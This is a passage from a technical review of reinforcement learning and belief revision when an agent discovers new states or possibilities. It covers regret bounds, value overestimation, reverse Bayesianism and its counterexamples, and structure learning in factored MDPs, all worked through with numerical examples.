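up to logarithmic factors. All three terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms also appear in the bound for UCBMQ, which knows all its states. The third comes from the wait for discoveries. For each state, the proof allows up to √T episodes before the agent becomes aware of it, and charges up to H for each of those episodes. It does this for S states at each of H steps, which gives H²S√T.

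Zhu and colleagues call their bound comparable with the best existing ones, which is true of how it grows with T, since its first and third terms both grow as √T. But the third term is √(HS/A) times as large as the first, or about 16 times with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions. They acknowledge that their bound matches UCBMQ's only if H is at most A/S, which in this example would require at least 1,000 actions.

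After a million episodes, the third term alone is 10 million, which is already the most the agent could have lost, at 10 per episode. The bound also hides large constants. One step of the proof multiplies the terms by as much as (1 + 167/H)^(H−1), which for H = 10 is about 170 billion. With this factor included, the bound in the example falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than 10²⁶ episodes. Proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary, so the method might do far better in practice, but Zhu and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

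### Averages or optimism?

A simpler way to treat a new state is to give it the highest possible value, H. UCBMQ already does this for every state on its list. A state's starting estimates do not change until the agent first visits it, so the agent can create them on arrival, without a list, and behave just as if they had been there from the beginning. The bonus depends only logarithmically on the number of states, so a generous guess at that number is enough.

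An agent that does this keeps the original bound for UCBMQ, without the third term. The bound does not require the homeland condition, because no state can be worth more than H. It also does not require the agent to encounter every state. This largely supports Halpern and colleagues. Unknown states do not prevent an agent from learning if it recognises a new state when it sees one and already knows its actions.

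In most runs of realistic length, the averaging rule also gives a starting value of H. All the upper estimates start at H, and the bonus is so large that they stay there for a long time. In the example with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, and with δ at 0.05, the agent would have to try an action about 2.3 million times before its upper estimate could fall below 10. The run has only a million episodes, so every known state keeps an upper estimate of 10, and so does their average. Under Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, the agent very probably finds any given state within the first √T episodes, so the average can be below 10 at that point only if T is at least about 70 trillion.

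A smaller bonus would make the two rules differ sooner. Using the average could then spare the agent some visits to mediocre places if the homeland condition were true, but could make it miss the best state for good if the condition were false. An agent that starts from H makes extra visits because of its optimism, but it can recover from a wrong guess.

### When every state already has a value

So far the agent has kept a table with an entry for each state it knows, so it can recognize a new state by its missing entry. In large problems, engineers usually replace the table with a neural network that takes a description of a state and returns a value. The network returns a value for any description, however unlike its training data, so the agent can keep running without a rule for new states. Each new state starts with whatever value the network extrapolates from the old ones.

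Suppose a straight line replaces the network, and three known states at positions 1, 2 and 3 have values of 2, 4 and 6. The line through these points gives a new state at position 2.5 a value of 5, which is probably a better guess than the known states' average of 4. Engineers use such methods because nearly every state in a large problem is new, so an agent using a table would learn almost nothing. But the same line gives a state at position 10 a value of 20, even if no state can be worth more than 10, and nothing in the calculation marks that value as a guess.

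*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines extrapolation error as the difference between values computed from limited data and the true values. When values are stored in a table, the definition assumes that every untried action leads to an artificial final state with a preset reward. An engineer can look up and change that reward, but the value a network gives an untried action depends on what the network has learned about other states.

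These errors also tend to be overestimates. In Q-learning, a common method that UCBMQ refines, the agent values a state by the highest estimate among its actions. Suppose a new state has four actions, each worth 4, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 3. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four is 5 unless all four are 3, which happens one time in sixteen. The agent therefore values the state at about 4.9 on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error then spreads because the agent uses the inflated value to update the states that lead there.

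An agent that keeps exploring can correct such a mistake by visiting the state, but one that learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour (offline reinforcement learning) cannot. Most of the recent evidence comes from the offline setting. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), which starts its agents from a small number of demonstrations, warns that a network trained mainly on successful examples may greatly overestimate the value of anything outside them. Part of its remedy is to divide the range of possible values into fixed bins and have the network choose among them. In the example of the line, this would prevent a value of 20, but the network could still choose 10 for a state worth nothing.

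Other remedies make the agent more cautious about unfamiliar actions. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning, which trains the network without evaluating actions outside the record. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that another well-known method, which deliberately lowers the values of such actions, lowered them more than necessary. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) corrects the values of actions that lie between or close to recorded ones, and describes actions further away as an open challenge.

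*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate helpful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones instead of discouraging them all. One of its checks finds that the helpful group has higher values than the harmful group. But the network itself predicts these values, so this check cannot show whether the network is wrong about both groups.

These methods deal mainly with unfamiliar actions in familiar states. An unfamiliar state is probably harder, since the agent has no recorded action there to rely on. Implicit Q-learning, for example, keeps bad guesses out of training, but the trained network still returns a value for a state it has never seen. I expect overestimation in such states too, though these papers offer little direct evidence of how often it occurs.

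Learning about a new state can also make the agent's value estimates for old states worse. Suppose the agent visits position 10 and finds that the state there is worth 1. The line that best fits all four points now gives the three old states values of about 4.1, 3.8 and 3.5 instead of 2, 4 and 6, so the worst of them now appears to be the best. A network is more flexible than a line and could fit all four points, but updating it for a new input may still change its output for earlier ones. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) gives this as a reason not to represent values with a single network in problems with hidden states. A table avoids this problem because adding an entry doesn't change the others.

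An agent that uses a neural network needs a separate detector to notice a new state, one that compares the current input with the training data. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested several such detectors on reinforcement learning agents. They found that it was difficult to distinguish harmless new situations from potentially unsafe ones, and that how good a detector appeared depended on the test's definition of "unknown".

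## How should beliefs change when a new possibility is discovered?

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to give it some probability. Since probabilities must sum to one, the agent has to take that probability from the possibilities it already knew. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, does not cover this case.

### Why Bayes' rule does not apply

Bayes' rule is for an agent that has already considered some claim E and now learns that E is true. Its new probability for any other claim H is

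P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

When the agent learns that E is true, it drops every possibility in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6, and B and C 0.2 each. If it learns that C is false, A rises to 0.75 and B to 0.25, so A remains three times as likely as B.

The formula requires the probability that the agent gave E before it learned anything. An agent that was unaware of C has no such probability, and if its designer set it to zero, the formula would divide by zero. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* therefore treats a discovery as a change to the list of possibilities rather than as information about a fixed list.

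### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when an agent's awareness grows, the probability ratios among the possibilities it already knew should stay the same. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, then discovers C, which is incompatible with both, and gives it 0.2. A and B share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to one, so A falls to 0.6 and B to 0.2. In general, if the new possibility receives probability c, the agent multiplies every old probability by 1 − c. The name refers to the fact that Bayes' rule undoes this change: if the agent later rules out C, A and B return to 0.75 and 0.25.

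An agent that estimates probabilities by counting follows this rule automatically, because seeing a new outcome does not change the counts for the old ones. If it has seen A 75 times and B 25 times, and then sees C 25 times, its estimates go from 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B to 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, which Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, restate. In their model, a state specifies what each available action would lead to, and the agent ranks bets whose prizes depend on the state. Five of the assumptions are standard in expected utility theory:

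- The agent can rank any two bets, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
- No bet is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Mixing two bets with the same third bet, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- A better prize in a state that the agent considers possible makes a bet better.
- The agent prefers some bets to others.

The sixth, awareness consistency, requires the agent to keep its earlier ranking of two bets after a discovery if the bets pay the same as each other in every new state.

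Awareness consistency keeps the ratios fixed. Before discovering C, the agent is indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if B happens and a bet that gives a one-in-three chance of the same prize if A happens, because each has a 0.25 chance of winning. Neither bet pays anything if C happens, so the agent must still be indifferent after it discovers C. B must therefore still be a third as likely as A, whatever the probability of C.

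The argument relies on hypothetical bets. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) reports a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that after a new consequence is discovered, the model does not uniquely predict choices among the actions that are actually available.

### Dividing up the new share

The assumptions do not determine C's probability. If the agent gave C 0.5 instead of 0.2, A would fall to 0.375 and B to 0.125, and their ratio would still be three to one. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this in their conclusion. Their rule also does not determine how to divide the new probability among several states if a discovery adds more than one.

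Chakravarty and colleagues handle the division by assuming what they call act independence, meaning that the result of one action is statistically independent of the results of the others. Suppose a robot knows two routes to the café. It believes that the north route always keeps it dry and that the south route leaves it wet a quarter of the time. It then discovers that the north route can also leave it wet, with probability 0.2.

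| North route | South route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Dry | Wet | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Wet | Dry | – | 0.15 |
| Wet | Wet | – | 0.05 |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the first two figures in the last column, and act independence gives the other two by dividing the new 0.2 in a ratio of three to one. Neither rule determines the total of 0.2, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume the agent learns from the discovery itself. Predicting how likely the agent is to discover something new is a separate problem.

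Independence is reasonable if the robot gets wet from a sprinkler on one route and a puddle on the other, but not if rain falls on both. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, where both risks depend on how common the virus is. They show that in such cases the agent also needs to know how strongly the results are correlated.

Even then, reverse Bayesianism can give a strange result. Suppose the north route is wet only when the south route is wet too. The whole 0.2 then goes to the state in which both are wet. Since the first two states stay at 0.60 and 0.20, the chance that the south route is wet rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If the robot had learned the 0.25 from thousands of trips along the south route, a discovery about the north route would be no reason to change it. A more sensible assignment would be 0.75 to both routes being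 dry, 0.05 to only the south route being wet and 0.20 to both being wet, but this changes the ratio between the first two states from 3:1 to 15:1.

### Adding a possibility or splitting one

Discovering C was an expansion, because C could not occur together with any possibility on the old list. A refinement instead divides an old possibility, as when we learn that A can happen in two ways. The probabilities of the two ways must add up to A's probability, and reverse Bayesianism requires A to stay at 0.75 and B at 0.25. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended this requirement in 2017, arguing that finding our categories too coarse gives us no reason to change how likely we think each category is. In Karni and Vierø's model, discovering a new action is a refinement, because each old state splits into one new state for each outcome the action could have.

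The new probabilities depend on how the agent classifies the discovery. If C is a separate possibility, A falls to 0.6. If C is a kind of B, A stays at 0.75 and C's share comes out of B's 0.25. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows with two examples that a discovery can be both an expansion and a refinement.

In her first example, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that another tenant may live there. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally likely before, so under reverse Bayesianism they must remain equally likely, and the probability that the other tenant is singing must be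 zero.

Applying the rule only to claims that exclude each other does not help. The landlord and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, and together they cover every case, so each keeps 0.5. The landlord and Bob must also stay equally likely, so Bob keeps 0.5 too, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant. A sensible guest would probably lower the probabilities of Bob and the landlord equally and accept that a tenant is now more likely to be singing than the landlord.

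Her other example is a fair ten-pence coin. Someone believes that the tails side always shows a lion, and so gives heads, tails and the lion 0.5 each. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. The probabilities have the same structure as before, with heads in the place of the landlord and the lion in the place of Bob. But this time heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's share should come only from the lion. With 0.2 for the other tenant and 0.1 for Stonehenge, the sensible answers are:

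| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both examples, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

No rule that uses only the old probabilities can produce both answers. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while a close friend of both Bob and the landlord would be astonished. She suggests that these earlier attitudes determine how beliefs change, though she does not claim that this explains cases involving radically new concepts.

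An artificial agent may have no such attitudes, but its knowledge of causes could serve the same purpose. If its model of the coin specifies that the picture on the tails side has no effect on the toss, it has a reason to keep the probability of heads at 0.5, provided it can carry this structure over to the larger model. It has no comparable reason to keep the probability that a tenant is singing at 0.5.

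### When the discovery is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson object to the rule for a different reason. Becoming aware of a new possibility can itself make one old possibility more likely relative to another.

In one of their examples, a woman wonders which film her local cinema will show tonight. It will be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. She speaks both languages poorly, and it occurs to her that the dialogue may be easy or difficult. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects easy dialogue. She also associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose she first gave thriller and comedy a probability of 0.5 each. She now gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her probability for a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3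 = 0.62. Her new awareness is a refinement, so under reverse Bayesianism this probability should have stayed at 0.5.

A defender of the rule could reply that the woman already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller from the start, so she is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed to infer this, but could not have done so because she had not considered that a film can be simple in its language.

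Another of their examples is an expansion. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered, and he becomes less sure of the affair.

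We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose that before that evening he gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. The chance of such a sighting is 0.2 if they are having an affair and 0.005 if they are only friends. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an affair after the sighting is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0045), or about 82 per cent. Now suppose that, if they are friends, there is a one-in-ten chance that they are planning a party, and that the chance of such a sighting is also 0.2 if they are. The chance of the sighting given friendship rises to 0.0245, and the probability of an affair falls to about 48 per cent.

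The man has reinterpreted old evidence using a longer list of explanations, without observing anything new since the sighting. An artificial agent that keeps its records could do the same by assigning starting probabilities to the explanations on the longer list and applying Bayes' rule to the whole record again. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same if the discovery changes neither their relative starting probabilities nor how well each explains the record. The agent still needs a starting probability for the new possibility, which it cannot get from the record.

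### Can the rule be repaired?

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for pairs of possibilities when the discovery is irrelevant to them as evidence. Mahtani quotes a test for irrelevance from a 2019 version of their work. Under this test, a discovery is irrelevant to A and B if the new possibilities exclude both of them, or if the ratio of A's probability to B's, given that one of the new possibilities is true, equals the ratio before the discovery.

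This restriction works in the singer example. The other tenant excludes both the landlord and Bob, so those two must stay equally likely, while the chance that some tenant is singing can rise. But it fails in the coin example. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so these must also stay equally likely, and heads falls below 0.5 as soon as Stonehenge receives any probability. In the cinema example, the new possibilities are easy and difficult dialogue, and one of them is always true. The test then only requires the ratio to stay the same if it stays the same, so it gives the woman no guidance.

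Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, which requires the old probabilities to stay the same only conditional on the old list being complete. In the first example, A must have a probability of 0.75 if C is false. The surprise party example nearly satisfies this rule, because if the man learned that no one was planning a party, the probability of an affair would be about 83 per cent, close to the original 82. But in a refinement the old list already covered every case, so the rule would again prevent the woman at the cinema from changing her mind about thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could ever break this rule in an expansion.

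The 2020 paper by Karni and colleagues deals with discoveries that rule out a possibility. For example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month, and he thinks the drug has an even chance of getting him ready by next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This eliminates the state in which the drug has him ready next month and adds a possible state in which it ends his career.

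Karni and colleagues therefore weaken awareness consistency, requiring the ratios to stay the same only among states that the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. This helps when a discovery rules out some old possibilities but leaves several others. In the athlete's case only one old state remains, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule does not constrain his new beliefs. It also does not help with the cinema or the surprise party, where an old possibility becomes less likely but not impossible.

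Some defenders of the rule divide the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility without changing any ratios, then learns something that does change them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing in their examples prompts the second step. Mahtani adds that if the new possibility starts with probability zero, the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to raise it. For the second step, an artificial agent could go back over its records, as in the calculation about the party. The timing can also affect what the agent does. Karni and colleagues point out that the athlete may still take the drug if he has to decide after realising that it might end his career but before realising that it cannot have him ready in a month.

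An agent could instead keep the old ratios and revise its second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about which probabilities are correct. In a simple version, the woman at the cinema has two theories about the owner, one giving a thriller a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If she trusts them equally, a thriller has a probability of 0.5 overall. When she thinks of language difficulty, she might raise her trust in the first theory to 0.75, which raises the probability of a thriller to 0.65. The ratio of thriller to comedy stays the same within each theory.

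This could also explain the man's growing doubt about the affair, but not how far trust should shift. It also doesn't solve the coin example. Heads and the lion are equally likely under every theory in which the coin is fair and its tails side always shows a lion. If each theory keeps its ratios, the two outcomes stay equally likely however the agent weights the theories.

### What people do

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people follow the rule in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 344 participants at two German universities watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, and then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then added 15 balls from another urn, all worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The participants saw the new prize but did not know how many balls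 carried it, and they estimated the probabilities again. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

The 15 new balls made up 20% of the 75 now in the urn, so the correct probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48. Participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts, and the average ratio between the two estimates changed by less than 0.04 in each of the four versions of the experiment. The change was statistically significant in one version, where the experimenters had warned that they might add new prizes and the new prize was high. In that version, 61 of 100 participants shifted the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

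Individual participants varied a lot around these averages. Only 68 of 343 kept the ratio exactly constant. Most of the others changed it slightly, some upwards and some downwards, so people did not depart from the rule in any consistent direction.

The same experiment suggests that people do not expect an event they have no reason to foresee. Before the new urn appeared, nearly all participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to one, leaving nothing for a third. The answers of 151 participants are weak evidence, because the experimenters had told them that the urn contained exactly two prizes. The other 193 had heard that new balls might be added at any point, but 182 of them still left no probability for a third prize. However, the experimenters asked only about the two known prizes, which may have encouraged participants to make those probabilities add up to one.

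In the second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked participants directly about colours they had not seen. The pandemic stopped recruitment at 174 of the planned 300 participants. Each participant drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns, which held 100 marbles in two to four colours. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not. Under these conditions people did expect unseen colours, and about a third still allowed for them after the last draw.

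Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between participants' estimates for known colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, though two did before it. Depending on the comparison, between 30 and 54 per cent of participants kept the ratio exactly constant. Many of these participants left their estimates untouched, perhaps because a button on the screen let them re-enter their previous answers.

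The participants were not consistent reasoners in general. When a new colour appears, its estimated share should come largely from the share previously given to unseen colours. But when participants saw a fourth colour, their estimates for that colour and any still unseen added up to more than twice what they had previously allowed for unseen colours. People who make this mistake may still preserve the ratio between known colours, so agreement with reverse Bayesianism does not show that their beliefs are rational overall.

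The experiments also do not test the philosophers' counterexamples. When someone tips new balls into an urn, the old balls are still there in the same numbers, so keeping their ratio is clearly correct. In the examples of the coin, the cinema and the party, the dispute is about whether to keep the old ratio. Even if most people kept it in such cases, they might be wrong to do so.

The published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), comes closer to this question by adding a condition in which the old situation may have been replaced by a different one. Participants in this condition eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one, instead of fitting the new event into the old model.

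## How is the structure of a factored MDP learned when every variable is known?

When an agent discovers a new variable, it must learn what the variable affects and what affects it. The methods for this extend older ones, in which the agent knows every variable from the start and learns only how they influence one another.

### One network for each action

In a factored MDP, a state assigns a value to each of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ. For each action, a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) describes how these values change in one step. It is a graph with two layers of nodes, one for the current variables and one for the same variables a step later, which are marked with a prime. An arrow from Y to X′ means that the next value of X depends on the current value of Y. The variables with arrows into X′ are its parent set.

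Parent sets can differ between actions. Whether Coffee-Robot is wet after it moves depends on whether it was already wet, whether it is raining and whether it has the umbrella. If it buys coffee indoors instead, the result depends only on whether it was already wet.

The probability of a whole next state is the product of one factor per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = Pₐ(x₁′ | parents of X₁′) × … × Pₐ(xₙ′ | parents of Xₙ′)

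Each factor uses the values that the parents have in the current state s.

For Coffee-Robot, a full table has a row for each of the 256 state-action pairs. Each row gives the probabilities of 64 next states, and because these sum to one, the agent must learn 63 per row, or 16,128 in total. The product formula alone reduces this to 1,536, because each row then needs one probability for each of the six variables. If each variable also has at most two parents, the parents have at most four combinations of values, so 96 probabilities are enough (4 actions × 6 variables × 4 combinations). In the actual problem, some variables need a third parent under some actions, while others need only one. The agent also learns faster, since each combination of two parents' values covers 16 of the 64 states, and a trial in any of them improves the same estimate.

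The product formula assumes that, given the current state and action, the next values are independent of one another, which can be false. Suppose again that delivery works nine times in ten and a failed attempt changes nothing. The robot then loses its coffee exactly when the owner gets it. With separate factors, the owner gets the coffee with probability 0.9 and the robot keeps it with probability 0.1, so the model gives a 9 per cent chance that both have coffee and a 9 per cent chance that neither does, though both outcomes are impossible. A designer can avoid the error here by leaving the robot's coffee unchanged in the model, since the episode ends once the owner has some. DBNs can also include arrows between next values, but Innes and Lascarides make the common assumption that there are none.

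### Scoring the parent sets

The agent can use Bayes' rule to compare possible parent sets. The posterior probability of a set is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if that set is correct. Innes and Lascarides use a prior that favors sets with fewer parents. It is the product of a factor ρ, below 0.5, for each variable in the set and a factor 1 − ρ for each variable outside it.

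The probability of the data is harder to calculate, because a parent set does not specify how likely X′ is to be 1 for each combination of its parents' values. The method averages over all the possibilities. It uses pseudo-counts, which work like imaginary observations made before the real ones. If X has two values and each has a pseudo-count of 1, the chance that the next observation is 1 is

(ones so far + 1) / (observations so far + 2)

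Suppose an agent has taken the same action eight times. X′ was 1 all four times that Y was 1, and 0 all four times that Y was 0. If Y is a parent of X′, the agent keeps separate counts for the two values of Y. The four ones then have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5. The four zeros also have probability 1/5, so all eight outcomes together have probability 1/25.

If X′ has no parents, all eight observations share one set of counts. The four ones again have probability 1/5, but including them in the counts lowers the probability of the four zeros to 1/6 × 2/7 × 3/8 × 4/9 = 1/126. The probability of all the data is therefore 1/630, or about 0.00159.

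With ρ = 0.1, the posterior probability that Y is a parent is

0.1 × 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.00159) ≈ 0.74

Eight trials are therefore enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.74. If the pattern continued for another eight, it would reach 0.997.

The calculation also lowers the probability of parents that don't help predict X′. Suppose X′ was 1 twice and 0 twice for each value of Y. The data then have probability (1/30)² = 0.00111 with Y as a parent and still 0.00159 without it, so the posterior for Y falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. Splitting the data by Y leaves fewer observations for each estimate, and here it doesn't improve the predictions because X′ was 1 equally often for both values of Y.

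Two candidates may fit the data equally well. If a third variable had the same value as Y in all eight trials, it would get the same score. The agent would have to reach states in which the two differ, so learning the structure depends on which actions it chooses. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) addresses this with an agent that keeps beliefs about both the structure and the probabilities, and chooses actions that balance learning against reward.

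The computation needed to score every parent set grows quickly with the number of variables. With 17 variables, each variable's next value has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible parent sets under each action. If the agent considers only sets of at most two variables, 154 remain.

### Independence that holds only sometimes

A parent set is the same in every state, but some parents matter only in certain circumstances. Suppose a wet robot stays wet. The next value of wetness after a move has three parents, so a table needs eight rows. A decision tree needs only four leaves:

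1. If the robot is already wet, it stays wet.
2. If it is dry and there is no rain, it stays dry.
3. If it is dry, it is raining and the robot has the umbrella, it stays dry.
4. If it is dry, it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, it gets wet.

Rain and the umbrella are irrelevant if the robot is already wet. Researchers call this context-specific independence. Innes and Lascarides first choose the parent set, then look for the most probable tree that tests only those parents.

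*Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2006) combined the two steps in a system called SPITI. It starts with empty trees, in which every variable's next value is independent of the current state, and adds a test on a variable when the data seem to require one. The parents of X′ are then the variables that its tree tests.

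SPITI uses the chi-square statistic to decide whether to add a test. The statistic measures how far the results on the two sides of a split differ from what independence would predict. In the eight-trial example it is 8. Degris and colleagues used 7.88 as one of their thresholds, which the statistic exceeds about one time in 200 in large samples when the variables are independent. At that threshold, SPITI would accept Y as a parent after eight trials but not after seven.

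A strict threshold can improve the agent's policy as well as simplify the model. In *Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs* (2012), a companion paper, the same researchers built models from 4,000 random steps using different thresholds. On Coffee-Robot and on a manufacturing problem with 17 variables, strict thresholds at least halved the size of the model and made the policy only slightly worse. On a problem with a lot of noise, the model shrank from more than 9,000 nodes to fewer than 300 and the policy improved, presumably because most of the extra branches had fitted noise.

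Innes and Lascarides' separate steps also help because they give the agent a probability for every parent set under consideration, which it can reuse when it discovers a variable.

Once the agent has a tree, it estimates the probabilities at each leaf by adding the pseudo-counts to the real counts. In the eight-trial example, the probability that X′ is 1 is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.83, when Y is 1, and about 0.17 when Y is 0. Both agents update their trees after each new trial instead of rebuilding them.

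### Planning without listing the states

A compact model is of limited use if the agent must still calculate a value for every state. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) presents a method that avoids this by storing values in decision trees too. Each leaf covers all the states that share a value, so the agent does one calculation per leaf. Innes and Lascarides call the method structured value iteration.

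In the simplified Coffee-Robot example, the only reward is 1, for the owner having coffee, and the discount factor is 0.8. The first value tree tests only whether the owner has coffee, and assigns a value of 1 if so and 0 if not. The agent then improves the tree in rounds.

In each round, the agent works backwards through every action. For delivery, it looks up which variables determine whether the owner will have coffee and builds a tree that tests them: whether the owner already has coffee, whether the robot has it, and where the robot is. If the robot has the coffee and is beside the owner, delivery is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After building one tree for each action, the agent combines them into a single tree and keeps the highest value at each leaf.

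In the second round, the value of 0.72 rises to 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.72), or about 0.78, because the robot can try again after a failure. Moving when the robot is at the café with coffee now has a value of 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.58. Further rounds bring the two values to the 0.78 and 0.63 calculated at the start. The final tree has five leaves, one for the owner having coffee and four for the combinations of the robot's coffee and location. The tree leaves out rain, wetness and the umbrella because they do not affect this reward.

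Boutilier and colleagues also identify problems on which their method does badly. Suppose the reward is how many of ten machines are running. Every machine affects the value in every state, so the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, although the reward is only a sum of ten terms. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) uses such sums as well as context-specific independence. Hoey, St. Aubin and colleagues replace trees with decision diagrams, whose branches can rejoin. A diagram for the ten machines needs only 66 nodes, because branches with the same number of machines running so far can merge. They used such diagrams on problems with up to 63 million states.

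Finding the best policy for a factored MDP can take exponential time even when the model is small, and no representation helps in every case.

### Guarantees when the structure is unknown

The earliest guarantees assumed that the agent knew the structure. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, gave the learner the graph and an approximate planner, so it had to learn only the probabilities. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of these probabilities, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states.

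Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, dropped the assumption that the graph is known. Their agent learns the graph during one long run with no resets, using a factored version of the RMAX algorithm to explore. According to Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs without Knowledge of the Transition Function's In-Degree*, this was the first method to learn the structure with a formal limit on the number of trials. The method still requires the largest number of parents of any variable as an input.

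The method relies on the fact that adding variables to the true parent set does not change the prediction. Suppose X′ is 1 with probability 0.9 when Y is 1 and 0.1 when Y is 0, and Z is an unrelated variable that is 1 half the time. If the agent predicts X′ from Y, adding Z leaves the estimates near 0.9 and 0.1. If it predicts X′ from Z alone, both estimates are near 0.5, and adding Y moves them to near 0.9 or 0.1, so the agent can reject Z as the sole parent.

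*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) uses this test to bound an agent's regret. The agent keeps every parent set of size m that has not yet failed the test. A wrong set can remain only if its predictions are close to those of the true set on the data so far.

The agent then plans optimistically, as RMAX does, but planning separately for every possible structure would take too long. If 15 pairs of parents remained for each of six variables, there would be over 11 million combinations. Rosenberg and Mansour let the optimistic planner choose the parent sets along with the action, as if the agent could decide which of the surviving structures was true, so one call to the planner covers all the combinations. In the resulting model, any variable might depend on any other, so the parent sets are no longer small. Rosenberg and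 Mansour make them small again by splitting each step into several smaller ones that pick out the chosen parents, halving the list of candidates each time.

With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most of the order of

C(n, m) × d × D × L × √(WT)

up to logarithmic factors. C(n, m) is the number of sets of size m that can be formed from n variables, and d is the number of state variables. The action counts among the n variables and can be a parent. W is the largest number of values any variable has, and L is the largest number of combinations of values that m parents can have. D is the diameter, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another if it takes the best route. The bound requires D to be finite, so it does not cover mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

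This bound is C(n, m)√L times as large as an earlier bound for a known structure. For Coffee-Robot with two parents plus the action, n is 7, m is 3 and L is 16, so the factor is 35 × 4 = 140. The average loss per step shrinks as 1/√T, so guaranteeing the same average takes 140², or about 20,000, times as many steps. Rosenberg and Mansour don't know whether the C(n, m) factor is necessary. They do prove that some dependence on m is unavoidable, because even with a known structure the worst-case regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents. With binary variables, each extra parent roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

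The gap can be much smaller in practice. In a test with four servers in a ring, where a failing server makes its neighbours more likely to fail, the agent had similar regret to an algorithm that knew the structure, and far lower regret than one that ignored it. But there are only four ways to choose three servers from four, so the search was easy.

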